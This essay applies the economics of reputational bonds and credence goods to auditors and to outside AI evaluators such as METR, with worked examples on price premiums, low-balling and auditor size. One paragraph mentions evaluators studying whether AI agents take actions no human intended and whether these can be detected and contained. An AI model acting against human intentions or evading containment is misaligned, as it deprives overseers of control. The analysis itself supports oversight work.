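# Reputation as a quality bond for auditors and AI evaluators, and harms larger than the bond

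## What it means to put a reputation at stake

A reputational bond is the future business or support an organisation would lose if others found out it had done poor work. Economists use the idea to explain why people trust services whose quality they cannot inspect, and auditing is the standard example. The idea is also relevant to a newer service, in which outside organisations test AI companies' advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

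A company that pays for an audit receives a signed opinion on its accounts, which can read exactly the same whether the auditor spent months checking carefully or hardly checked at all. *Long term trends in Auditor Choice* points out that investors cannot observe the quality of an audit before they use the audited figures. They cannot observe it afterwards either. If nobody can tell good audits from bad ones, a good audit costs more to carry out but earns the auditor nothing extra, so auditors need some other reason to do good work.

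### Auditors, AI evaluators and the people who rely on them

Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, starts from a conflict of interest, in which a company's managers prepare the accounts that outsiders use to judge them. Managers can produce the figures cheaply because they already need them to run the business, but outsiders have good reason to doubt the figures. An external auditor examines the accounts for errors and gives an independent opinion on them, so that shareholders, lenders, public authorities, employees and customers can deal with the company with more confidence.

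The audited company pays for the audit, though much of the benefit goes to others. In *United States v. Arthur Young Company* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an accounting firm's working papers on a client's tax reserves, Chief Justice Warren Burger called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes "ultimate allegiance" to the client's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* quotes his opinion.

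Sound companies want to hire auditors whose allegiance is to outsiders, even though the company pays the bill, because a trusted audit helps them raise money on better terms. Arruñada cites a study by Chow of American companies in 1926, before the law made audits compulsory. Demand for audits rose with a company's debt and with the share of its stock held outside management, as one would expect if outsiders are most suspicious of such companies. A company in trouble wants an auditor who will go along with it but whom outsiders still believe to be independent. Auditors' temptation to cheat comes largely from these clients.

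An AI evaluator works outside an AI developer and tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. It aims to learn whether the agents' developers are on track to lose control of them. Its earlier work measured what agents could do, from suggesting small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it publishes its work to inform decisions by the public, governments and companies.

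METR is funded by donations and a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use access and large amounts of free model usage that those companies provide. A developer that dislikes METR's findings therefore has no fee to cut, though it could presumably become less generous with access. An evaluator that charged developers for its assessments would be much closer to the auditor's position.

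### Quasi-rent, franchise value and the bond

Revenue and size do not measure what an organisation has at stake. Suppose a small audit firm takes in $10m a year and would avoid $9.4m a year in costs by closing, counting what its people and equipment could earn elsewhere. The remaining $0.6m is its quasi-rent, the revenue above the costs it could avoid by closing. Arruñada defines the same quantity in terms of a resource, as the difference between what the resource earns in its present use and the most it could earn in another.

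If the firm expects to earn that $0.6m every year indefinitely, and discounts future money at 10% a year, the stream is worth $0.6m ÷ 0.10, or $6m, today. This is its franchise value, the present value of future earnings beyond what its people and assets could earn elsewhere. For a nonprofit, the term also covers future support, such as grants that would stop if donors lost confidence. Staff who could quickly find equally good jobs add nothing to franchise value, however able they are.

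The reputational bond, B, is the present value of what the firm would lose if others found out that it had done poor work. B is $3m if a scandal would permanently halve the firm's quasi-rents, and $6m, its maximum, if a scandal would close the firm. A firm a hundred times larger whose fees only just covered its avoidable costs would have no bond. DeAngelo brought the idea into auditing in 1981. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises her model as one in which the quasi-rents from all of an auditor's clients form a "collateral bond" against cheating for the sake of one of them.

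### When the bond deters cheating

Let G be the gain from cheating: what the supplier saves, or what someone pays it, for delivering less than the promised quality. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the poor work and traces it to whoever did it. A supplier that cheats pockets G for certain and loses B with probability d, so on average it comes out ahead by G − d × B. The bond deters cheating when this figure is negative, that is, when

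d × B > G.

If an auditor could gain $1m by signing accounts it has not properly checked, with a 20% chance of detection, its bond must exceed $5m ($1m ÷ 0.20) to deter it. The small firm above stays honest if a scandal would close it, because its expected loss is 20% of $6m, or $1.2m. If a scandal would cost it only half its quasi-rents, the expected loss falls to $0.6m and cheating is profitable. The required bond rises to $20m at a 5% chance of detection and $100m at 1%, and no bond is large enough if there is no chance of detection.

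The reasoning is older than its use in auditing. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, applied it to officials who might take bribes, weighing the benefit of the bribe against the probability of being caught. A government can set wages that make honesty the better choice and recover the cost by charging officials an entrance fee. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied the reasoning to firms and their customers. They assumed that customers share what they know at no cost, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses every future sale at the high-quality price. Detection is then certain, and the condition reduces to B > G. A firm without quasi-rents would still cheat, so their model depends on prices above cost.

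The inequality is rough, and it omits delay and false alarms, which both matter for auditors. If the $6m loss arrives five years after the bad audit, it is worth only about $3.7m today at a 10% discount rate. The expected loss then drops from $1.2m to roughly $0.75m, which no longer outweighs a gain of $1m. Arruñada also warns that frivolous or hasty accusations can ruin an auditor who did nothing wrong. An auditor that might lose its reputation anyway has less reason to protect it, and only the extra risk from cheating deters it. If a cheat faces a 20% chance of ruin and a careful auditor 5%, the condition should use the 15% difference, which raises the required bond from $5m to about $6.7m.

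The condition also treats suppliers as purely calculating. Klein and Leffler made that assumption openly, supposing that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Many auditors and evaluators are surely more scrupulous, but the aim is to find out how much of their good conduct an outsider could count on if they were not.

### Deposits, warranties, damages and signals

A reputational bond is only loosely like a cash deposit. With a deposit, somebody holds the money, a rule fixes when the depositor forfeits it, and the forfeited money can go to the victims. A reputational bond has no holder, and clients or donors destroy it by deciding, one by one, to go elsewhere, which gives the victims nothing. Its size also changes with the organisation's prospects, so a bond that was large enough five years ago may have shrunk without outsiders noticing.

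A warranty promises repair, replacement or a refund, but someone has to establish that the product was defective. Klein and Leffler note that specifying and litigating such promises can be expensive, and suggest that the prospect of losing customers may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". A warranty would also be a weak remedy for a bad audit, because returning the fee does little for a bank that lent millions based on false accounts.

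Legal damages do cover at least part of that bank's loss, but a court needs proof. Arruñada stresses that clients and investors can act on evidence that no court would accept, and can respond by degrees, for instance by insisting on a lower fee. He adds that harsh liability makes auditors defensive, so they stick to facts they could defend in court and leave out the professional judgement that made their opinion worth having. This is a fair argument for not relying on courts alone, but it assumes that clients are well informed and hear about poor work, which is in doubt. Legal damages and lost reputation can also work together. *Long term trends in Auditor Choice* treats reputation and expected litigation payouts as separate assurances behind the higher fees of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and in the condition above an auditor's expected damages would add to d × B.

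Unlike a professional qualification, which shows what a supplier can do, the bond bears on what the supplier will choose to do. Klein and Leffler isolated that choice by giving every firm the same technology, so that any of them could make the good product and buyers were unsure only whether it would. In Arruñada's account, audit quality depends on both the competence to find errors and the willingness to give an objective opinion about them. An auditor with a lot to lose has a reason to hire competent people, but a large bond doesn't prove that it has done so.

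### Work that nobody may ever judge

Whether a bond has any effect depends heavily on d, which depends on what is being sold. Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality buyers discover by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). In 1973 Darby and Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute this to the seller's expertise, since the expert knows what the customer needs and the customer often cannot verify what she received, even after consuming it.

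Car repair is the usual example of a credence good. The driver can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed the new engine she paid for. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish between doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work not done. With audits and AI evaluations, the main worry is that the expert does too little. Every credence goods model they reviewed assumes either that customers can verify which treatment they received or that a liability rule protects them from an inadequate one. Where neither holds, the literature's reassuring results do not carry over.

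Klein and Leffler's product is an experience good, and audits fit that description poorly. Most companies keep reasonably honest books. If two clients in a hundred have a serious misstatement in their accounts, an auditor who checks nothing and approves everyone will be right 98 times, and those 98 opinions will look the same as a diligent auditor's. Audit fees also fit the description of a credence good. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a paper on the US audit regulator's website, examines audit partners at the Big Four's American operations. Clients pay more for a partner who specialises in their industry even when the audit is simple, but using a specialist is associated with a lower chance of restated accounts only when the audit is difficult. The extra fee for simple audits is smaller for clients with less of an informational disadvantage. These associations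 could have other explanations, but they are what one would expect if clients cannot tell how much expertise they need.

An audit is best thought of as a credence good with a small chance of becoming an experience good. A bankruptcy, fraud or restatement sometimes leads people to re-examine the auditor's work, which reveals the quality of those few audits. The chance of this happening is the upper limit on d.

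AI evaluations probably belong in the same region, for partly different reasons. If an evaluator reports that a model lacks some dangerous capability and nothing bad happens, the report may have been right, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model, or the developer's safeguards may have held. If something bad does happen, blame is still hard to assign, because the developer may have altered the model since the test, or users may have given it tools that the evaluator did not have. However, a second team with access to the same model can expose an error before any disaster by finding a capability that the first team missed. An evaluator can also publish its methods for critics to check, whereas users of an audit see the auditor's name but not the details of the examination. The value of d therefore depends on who else has access and how much the evaluator discloses.

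### Cheating and care

The condition d × B > G leaves out the harm that poor work does to other people. There are therefore two questions to ask about any auditor or AI evaluator. The first is whether its bond is large enough to stop deliberate cheating, given what a client or developer could offer and how rarely poor work comes to light. The second is whether the bond is large enough to make it take care in proportion to the possible harm, even when that harm far exceeds everything the organisation owns. Suppose an extra week of testing costs an evaluator $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $1bn disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That week is worth $1m to the people at risk, but how much is it worth to the evaluator?

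## Prices above cost as an assurance of quality

The small audit firm in the earlier example had a bond because it took in $0.6m a year more than it could save by closing. Competition should threaten that surplus, since rivals can undercut the firm until its fees just cover its costs. Klein and Leffler argued that to get good quality from firms facing such competition, buyers have to pay more than the work costs, so that the firms have something to lose. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

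### Why firms cheat at the competitive price

Klein and Leffler assume that only the threat of losing customers deters sellers from cheating on quality. Courts do not enforce promises of quality. Buyers can spot very bad work before they pay, but they need one period to tell careful work from barely passable work. All other buyers then learn of any cheating.

Suppose careful work costs 100 per job and careless work 60, each firm does one job a year, and the interest rate is 10%. If competition has pushed the price down to 100, a careful firm breaks even every year. A careless firm makes a profit of 40 in the first year and then loses all its customers, but it gives up no future profit because it would only have broken even on them. Every firm therefore cheats at a price of 100, even though buyers catch every cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than 60, so careful work disappears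 from the market, even though some buyers would gladly have paid 100 for it.

A higher price gives the firm a reason to keep its customers. At price p, a careful firm earns p − 100 a year. Cheating saves it 40 now and costs it p − 100 in every later year, a stream worth (p − 100) ÷ 0.10 today. The firm does careful work if

(p − 100) ÷ 0.10 ≥ 40,

so the price must be at least 104. The extra 4 is the price premium, and it gives the firm a bond of 40, exactly as large as the gain from cheating.

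Strictly, the bond is the firm's whole quasi-rent, which Klein and Leffler measure as the gap between price and salvageable cost. Suppose the 100 includes 4 a year as the return on specialised equipment that cost 40 and has no resale value. A firm that loses its customers also loses the use of the equipment, so at a price of 100 it already has 40 at risk and buyers need not pay anything extra. Klein and Leffler give the example of a franchise chain that makes its franchisees invest in premises on land the chain controls. If the chain expels a franchisee for poor quality, she loses much of her investment.

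The figure of 104 also depends on the firm doing one job a year whether or not it cheats. If a cheat could take on two jobs at once, the price would have to be about 109. With ten jobs it would have to be 500, and with eleven no price would be high enough, because every increase would add as much to the gain from cheating as to the reward for honesty. Klein and Leffler thought that most products were safe from this problem, since few manufacturers can suddenly multiply their output. They made an exception for money, because printing another note costs almost nothing. An auditor that signs opinions without looking at the accounts may be able to expand almost as easily, limited mainly by how many clients will hire it at short notice.

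### When poor work rarely comes to light

So far buyers have caught every cheat within a year. Suppose instead that each year's careless work has a chance d of coming to light at the end of that year, and otherwise stays hidden for good. Write m for the premium and r for the interest rate. Cheating for a year still saves 40, but the firm now loses its future premiums, worth m ÷ r, only with probability d. It does careful work if d × m ÷ r ≥ 40, which means that

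m ≥ 40 × r ÷ d.

A firm might also plan to cheat every year until someone catches it. It would earn m + 40 a year instead of m, but the risk of discovery makes those earnings worth less, as if the interest rate were r + d. Comparing (m + 40) ÷ (r + d) with m ÷ r gives the same minimum premium, so a firm earning at least that premium cannot gain by cheating for longer.

| Chance of discovery each year | Premium needed | Price | Resulting bond |
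|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 104 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 140 | 400 |
| 1% | 400 | 500 | 4,000 |

At a 1% chance of discovery, the customer pays 500 for careful work that costs 100 to produce. She could buy careless work for 60, so careful work is worth buying only if she values it at least 440 more. Customers who value it only 100 or 300 more go without careful work, even though the extra care costs just 40. Klein and Leffler recognised that the necessary premium could exceed what the better product was worth to buyers. They expected other arrangements, such as government standards or public supply, to take over where premiums became too high.

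A one per cent chance of exposure on each audit is plausible. The auditor in the earlier example, who checks nothing, faces that chance if half of the misstatements eventually surface.

These premiums apply to a firm with only one customer to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers respond to one bad product by abandoning a firm's whole range, the firm risks all its sales on the quality of each product. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing careless work, and one exposure drives all of them away. Skimping on every client saves the firm 4,000 a year but carries a 63% chance of at least one exposure, so a premium of about 6.3 per client is enough to deter it. DeAngelo's argument about large auditors uses similar reasoning. This reasoning depends heavily on clients leaving over a failure that happened to somebody else. If they don't, the required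 premium rises back towards 400.

### How competition uses up the premium

A premium of 4 looks like profit, which attracts new firms. They can't compete it away by cutting the price, because buyers know that a firm charging less than 104 would do better by cheating, and they won't buy from it. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by spending money on assets that are useless to anyone else, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising for the firm's name. A firm will spend up to 40 on these, since 4 a year for ever is worth 40 at 10% interest. Once it has spent 40, the premium is only a normal return on that money.

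If the firm cheats and loses its customers, the sign and the advertising become worthless, so Klein and Leffler compare the spending to collateral. Adding this 40 to the 40 of lost premiums would count the same loss twice, since the brand is worth 40 only because of the premiums it will bring in. Money already spent doesn't by itself affect what a firm does next. The prospect of losing future income deters cheating, and buyers can infer from the spending that the firm expects such income. A firm would lose money if it put up an expensive sign and then cheated a year later for less than the sign cost.

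By this reasoning, even uninformative advertising has a purpose. A celebrity who has never used the product can still reassure buyers if they know she was paid a lot. Competition also pushes firms to spend on things that customers enjoy. Klein and Leffler mention luxurious carpet cut to fit a shop, which is pleasant to walk on and nearly worthless elsewhere.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983) explains the premium as repayment for building up a good name. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), sets out the mechanism. Buyers judge a firm by its past work, so a newcomer can charge only 60, the price of careless work, even if it works carefully. It loses 40 in its first year and then earns a premium of 4 a year, which is worth 40. The price is again 104, and the premium is just large enough both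 to stop an established firm from cheating and to repay a new one for its initial loss.

Shapiro's firms build their reputations by selling good work below cost, which benefits customers more than a sign would. Klein and Leffler also count free samples and unexpectedly good quality as investments in a brand. In both accounts, an established firm's profits can look excessive if its reputation is left out of its assets, and Shapiro warned against inferring market power from such profits. Auditors' low bids for new clients resemble this pattern of early losses and later premiums, though there are other possible explanations for those bids.

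Shapiro's working paper also contains the formula for rare discovery. If true quality goes unseen with probability γ, r in his pricing equation becomes r ÷ (1 − γ), which is the same as dividing by d. Slow learning has the same effect, because a firm can cheat for longer when customers are reluctant to change their minds. He also worked out the effect of a fixed delay. If buyers always discover careless work, but only after five years, a cheat saves 40 in each of those years, and the premium must be 40 × (1.10⁵ − 1), or about 24.

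In his model, minimum standards also reduce the necessary premium. If a regulator bans the most careless work, so that the cheapest legal version costs 80 instead of 60, a cheat saves only 20. The necessary premium then halves at every level of d, from 400 to 200 in the 1% case. This helps buyers who want careful work but hurts those who were content with the cheapest version. Regulation and reputation can therefore work together, because the regulator limits how much a firm can save by cheating and the premium offsets the remaining savings.

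### Where the assumptions fail

Klein and Leffler conceded that the premium would be higher if buyers communicated imperfectly or if new customers who didn't know the firm's past kept arriving. Rao and Monroe (1996), in *Causes and Consequences of Price Premiums*, considered this the normal case, since most sellers can break a promise and then find a customer who doesn't know about it.

Better information about quality seems to help. *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006) describes a study by Jin and Leslie of restaurants in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had long checked the restaurants' hygiene. A new law left the inspections unchanged but made owners display the resulting grade of A, B or C. Diners soon began to choose by grade, restaurants paid more attention to cleanliness, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell significantly.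 This is encouraging evidence for reputation, but it depended on an official who could observe hygiene directly, and nobody can grade most audits that cheaply.

The firm must also expect to stay in business. If everyone knew which year would be its last, the firm would cheat in that year, and because everyone would expect this, it would have no incentive to maintain quality in any earlier year either. An uncertain ending does less damage but still raises the premium needed to deter cheating. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance each year of closing for reasons unrelated to its work. Its future premiums are then worth 4.5 times the annual premium instead of ten times, and the required premium rises from 4 to about 8.9, even if cheating is certain to be discovered. By the same reasoning, customers of a growing firm can pay a smaller premium, because the firm has more future sales to lose.

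Klein and Leffler also assumed that a cheat could not return to the industry under a new name. This assumption matters less in Shapiro's account. If newcomers can charge only 60 until they have proved themselves, a returning cheat that wants to pass for a careful firm must first lose 40, which is all it gained by cheating. The protection weakens if buyers will pay newcomers more. At a price of 80, an unknown firm can do careless work at a cost of 60, keep the 20, close, and reopen under another name. A cheat may also be able to buy a respectable name from someone else.

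Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that buyers know how large the premium needs to be. A firm that charges 140 might have costs of 100 and a lot to lose, or costs of 138 and almost nothing to lose. Klein and Leffler reply that people manage with rough rules, for instance that heavy advertisers tend not to deceive them. Rao and Monroe doubt that even sellers know their own costs exactly. Where failures are rare, buyers would also need to know d, because a price of 140 is enough if the chance of discovery is 10%, but 500 is necessary if it is 1%. They could hardly learn which is true from a decade of experience with one auditor.

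### Tests of the repeat-purchase mechanism

There is little direct evidence from real markets, because researchers, like buyers, have difficulty measuring quality and cost. Klein and Leffler noted that unbranded aspirin held 7% of the ordinary aspirin market but 1% of the children's aspirin market, which suggests, but does not show, that parents were paying for assurance when more was at stake. On the auction site eBay, where buyers rate sellers, early research by Resnick and Zeckhauser found little relation between a seller's reputation and the prices it obtained, though MacLeod reports that Cabral and Hortaçsu later found some evidence of one.

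Laboratory markets avoid the measurement problem because the experimenter sets the costs and can see the quality. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) compared trade with and without a third party to enforce quality. Without enforcement, buyers punished bad quality by ending the relationship, which gave sellers a strong incentive to deliver good quality. Successful relationships lasted a long time, with high quality and generous sharing of the gains from the start. When a third party enforced the contracts, the generosity and the long relationships disappeared, and most people traded once with whoever was available. These results are largely what Klein and Leffler would have predicted.

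In a later laboratory labour market, Falk and his co-authors found that workers put in high effort even though they could have shirked and moved to another firm. This suggests that reputation can work between two parties even when news of cheating doesn't reach the whole market. Ordinary decency may be part of the explanation. *Social Preferences and Relational Contracting Performance* reports that people's concern for others, measured in separate tests, predicted how they behaved in a similar experimental market. Such experiments may therefore overstate how much good conduct the premium would produce in firms as calculating as those in Klein and Leffler's model.

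Wu and Roe (2007), in *Discretionary Latitude and the Nature of Relational Contracting*, tested whether ending the relationship was the best punishment available. In 18 sessions, 216 participants made 1,313 trades. A buyer offered a contract stating a price and a quality, and the seller who accepted it then chose what quality to deliver. In one version, the experimenters enforced both terms. In the repeat-purchase version, they enforced only the price, so a disappointed buyer could only trade with someone else next time. A third version let the buyer add a bonus after seeing the quality, and a fourth let the buyer pay more or less than the agreed price.

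Trade was most efficient under full enforcement, followed by the version that bound neither side, and least efficient in the repeat-purchase version. Buyers who were free to change the price made a deduction in 58% of trades and paid a bonus in 12%. Those who could only add a bonus did so in 27%. The paper is a preliminary conference draft, so its exact ranking calls for caution, although its repeat-purchase version reproduced many of the results that Brown and colleagues had obtained in another country. A larger limitation is that buyers in both experiments learned the quality and could then decide whether to trade with the seller again. The results support the idea that a premium can sustain quality when buyers discover poor work quickly, but the experiments did not test what happens when they discover it only once in a hundred times.

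### Contracts that may do better

MacLeod explains why one might expect the repeat-purchase version to do badly. Even a careful seller occasionally fails, and a buyer whose only response is to leave will sometimes leave a seller who did nothing wrong. Suppose customers abandon a careful firm in 5% of years and a careless one in 15%. The premium then has to be 60, whereas 40 would be enough with the same 10-point difference if careful firms were never blamed. Because a careful firm can expect to lose its customers sooner, each year's premium must be larger to give it enough to lose.

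He argues that a payment tied to results usually works better. The seller can promise compensation for each failure when failures are rare, or the buyer can promise a bonus for each success when successes are rare, as in research. Customers then leave only if the other side refuses to pay what it promised, so one unlucky failure no longer destroys a sound business. A bonus also puts the buyer's reputation at stake, so the seller can be trustworthy without receiving all the gains from the relationship.

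His argument is persuasive for goods whose defects both sides can see, but it is less helpful when defects are rarely discovered. If careless work is discovered 1% of the time, the promised compensation must be at least 4,000 to outweigh a saving of 40. A court that reliably enforced the promise would remove the need for a premium, as long as the seller had 4,000 to pay. Without a court, the seller will pay only if its future business is worth at least 4,000, which at 10% interest again requires a premium of 400 a year.

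## Client-specific quasi-rents, low first-year fees and auditor size

Klein and Leffler's careful firms have something to lose because customers knowingly pay extra for quality. An auditor can have something to lose even if its clients care nothing for quality. Changing auditors is expensive, so an auditor can charge an existing client slightly more than the work costs. DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981) uses this advantage to explain why auditors bid so low for new clients. Her *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) argues that the same advantage gives large audit firms more reason than small ones to be honest.

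### Why auditors bid below cost

A new auditor has to learn about the client's business and records, and the client has to spend time choosing the auditor and answering its questions. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 100 a year to carry out, the first one costs an extra 33, changing auditors costs the client 11, and the interest rate is 10%.

The incumbent can charge up to 11 more than a rival would ask for its first audit. If it charges any more, the client saves money by leaving. Rivals know that whoever wins the client will later enjoy the same advantage, so they cut their first fee until the whole relationship only just breaks even. If the later fee is F, the first fee is F − 11, and the costs in that year are 133. The auditor breaks even when its first-year loss equals the present value of its later surpluses:

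133 − (F − 11) = (F − 100) ÷ 0.10.

The later fee is therefore 104 and the first fee 93. The auditor loses 40 on its first audit and then earns 4 a year above its costs. This 4 a year is its client-specific quasi-rent, and the yearly quasi-rents are together worth 40. Low-balling means setting the first fee below that year's cost, as the auditor does here. Either cost of changing auditors is enough to cause low-balling, but the two costs affect the fees differently.

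| Auditor's start-up cost | Client's switching cost | First fee | Later fee | First-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 11 | 93 | 104 | 40 |
| 33 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 30 |
| 0 | 11 | 90 | 101 | 10 |

If changing auditors costs the client nothing, the first-year fee equals the later fees. An outsider who saw only the fees would notice nothing unusual, even though the auditor lost 30 in its first year.

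### Whether low bids compromise the auditor

In the 1970s, American legislators worried that an auditor that lost money on a new client by charging a low first fee would go easy on the client to keep its business until the auditor had recovered the loss. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, added that firms might use audits as loss leaders for more profitable consulting work. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, trace these concerns and find similar ones among Chinese and European regulators.

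DeAngelo thought that critics were wrong to blame the low first-year fee. The auditor cannot recover the 40 it lost in the first year, whatever it does next. If the client later demands a favour, the auditor has to consider only what it would lose by refusing, which is 4 a year from then on. An auditor that had taken on the client without the first-year loss would face the same temptation. Barua and colleagues make the same point about sunk costs.

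The expected 4 a year does give the client some power. It can threaten to leave, which would be a loss worth 40 to the auditor. The threat is credible because leaving costs the client 93 plus 11, the same as the 104 it costs to stay. An auditor that expected no quasi-rents from the client could let it go.

Banning low bids could therefore make auditors less independent. If a regulator required new auditors to charge at least their first-year cost of 133, a client would have to spend 144 to leave, so its incumbent could charge up to 144. The quasi-rent would rise from 4 a year to 44, and the auditor would have eleven times as much to lose by displeasing the client. In practice rivals would probably find other ways to compete, such as offering free advice, but a higher first fee still needn't make an auditor more independent.

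The sunk-cost argument is sound for a calculating firm, but I am less sure it holds for a partner whose superiors expect him to recover an early loss. Critics also worry that an auditor on a low fee will skimp on the first audit. A calculating firm would skimp just as readily if the fee were high, because an hour saved is worth the same to it either way. But a partner with a fixed budget for the job might skimp more when the fee is low.

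### Evidence on first-year fees

Researchers can often see an auditor's fees but rarely its costs, so most have tested whether first fees are lower than later ones. Craswell and Francis (1999) used Australian data in *Pricing Initial Audit Engagements* to compare DeAngelo's theory with one Dye published in 1991. Dye predicted that low-balling would disappear where companies have to publish their audit fees, because investors who saw a low first fee would realise the auditor was counting on later profits from the client and would trust the audit less.

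Australian companies had to publish their audit fees, and Craswell and Francis found no general discount for new clients. They found one only when companies moved from a smaller auditor to one of the Big Eight, which resembles the low introductory prices of Shapiro's sellers. The general result favours Dye, although DeAngelo's model would also predict little or no discount if changing auditors cost the clients themselves very little.

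Barua and colleagues surveyed 34 other studies published between 2011 and 2018 and found that 27 reported a significant discount in the year a company changed auditors. They suspected that researchers had measured the fees incorrectly. An American company's annual audit fee includes reviews of its quarterly accounts. If the company changes auditors in the autumn, the old auditor has already done some of these reviews, but the company has to disclose only what it paid the new one. The new auditor's fee for part of a year then looks like a discount.

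To check, they examined 46,970 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 changes of auditor. Only 17% of the changes came in the first quarter, and 62% of the companies disclosed only the new auditor's fee. With the usual method they found a large discount. When they kept only the companies that disclosed both auditors' fees and added the two together, the total was higher than normal. They also used the date of each appointment to estimate what the new auditor would have charged for a full year, and this too was higher than normal.

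DeAngelo's model doesn't allow a first fee above the later ones. Auditors could still be low-balling, however, because one that charged 110 for a first audit costing 133 would lose money. Barua and colleagues also found no discount in the year after the change, but this is a weaker test, since the model predicts a normal fee once the auditor knows the client. Another possible explanation is that auditors compete less fiercely than DeAngelo assumed. Barua and colleagues cite Chan's extension of her model, in which auditors who specialise face less competition and needn't discount.

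Unusually high fees are not good evidence of quasi-rents either. *Do clients get what they pay for?* (2018) describes research by Doogar and colleagues, who found that companies with such fees kept paying them after changing auditors. If the excess had been profit for the incumbent, rivals should have charged less to win the client. Doogar and colleagues concluded that the excess largely reflected costs that any auditor of that company would face.

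*A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and “Lowballing”* (1994) reports on sixteen laboratory markets in which experimenters set the costs and sellers played auditors. Switching sellers had no direct cost. Sellers differed in cost and quality, and a seller and its existing buyer knew more than outsiders about how these would change. Low-balling was still common, though the exact prices mostly differed from the predictions. Sellers misreported only when the extra future profit exceeded the extra cost of misreporting. This supports DeAngelo's view that future profits create the temptation to misreport, although the comparison is harder for an auditor who has to guess the chance of detection.

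Research on real audits has found little harm from low first-year fees. Barua and colleagues found no link between these fees and restated accounts, auditors' warnings or other signs of poor work. Cho, Kwon and Krishnan (2020), in *Audit fee lowballing*, studied first-year discounts of at least 30% and found that audits did not suffer when auditors later recovered the discount. In China, however, Huang and colleagues linked discounts to more sanctions for bad audits and more manipulation of earnings, but only when the signing partners changed along with the firm. None of these studies measured the future quasi-rents, which DeAngelo considered the real danger.

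### Why size should make an auditor more honest

DeAngelo argued that having many clients puts an auditor in a stronger position, even if quasi-rents give each client some power over it. She defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions. If an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a false entry and a 90% chance of reporting what it finds, its audit quality is 72%. Her argument about size mainly concerns the chance of reporting.

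Suppose an auditor finds a false entry, and the client threatens to leave unless the auditor keeps quiet. Refusing would cost the auditor 40. If it keeps quiet and the truth comes out, it may lose some of its other clients. If all clients are worth the same, the other clients are worth 360 in total to a firm with ten clients and 39,960 to a firm with a thousand.

Let s be the share of the other clients who would leave after a scandal, with d again the detection probability. The small firm will refuse to keep quiet if d × s × 360 is more than 40, that is, if d × s exceeds 11%. The large firm will refuse if d × s exceeds 0.1%. If the chance of detection is 10% and a fifth of the other clients would leave, d × s is 2%. The small firm then expects to lose about 7 by keeping quiet and the large firm about 800. Only the large firm's expected loss is more than 40, so only the large firm refuses.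 By the same arithmetic, an AI evaluator whose only clients were five developers would refuse if d × s exceeded 25%.

The 40 cancels out of this calculation. Doubling the cost of changing auditors would double both each client's power over its auditor and the amount the auditor could lose elsewhere. In Klein and Leffler's model, a higher premium always makes honesty more attractive because the savings from careless work stay the same. In this calculation, a higher premium makes honesty more attractive only if the client offers more than its own future business, or if the auditor can save money by doing less work.

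### Objections to the size argument

Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's reasoning "essentially mechanistic". The whole argument depends on an assumed learning curve and competitive bidding, and in 1986 nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. The cancellation above partly answers this objection. Low start-up costs would make every client less valuable, but a firm with a thousand clients would still have 999 times as much at stake with the others as with any one of them. The objection is stronger when a client can offer a large bribe, because small quasi-rents might not outweigh the bribe even in a large firm.

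Simunic and Stein also found the connection between the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. Part of the connection is that an auditor may lose clients for missing a fraud just as surely as for hiding one, which gives it a reason to look carefully. But a firm that looks less carefully saves money on every audit, so the temptation to do so also grows with the firm's size.

I think a more serious difficulty is that DeAngelo's argument assumes a scandal drives away the same share of clients from a large firm as from a small one. If every firm lost three clients after a scandal, both firms would risk 120 and size would make no difference. People might well treat one bad audit in a thousand as bad luck but one in ten as a warning. On the other hand, newspapers are more likely to report a failure by a famous firm, which raises d.

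The evidence on how clients react to criticism of their auditor is mixed. McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, review studies of publicly criticised British auditors. Firth found that auditors criticised by government inspectors lost clients and earned lower fees from new ones, though existing clients paid as much as before. Lennox found no fall in demand, using cases from the financial press, which may mostly cover large events.

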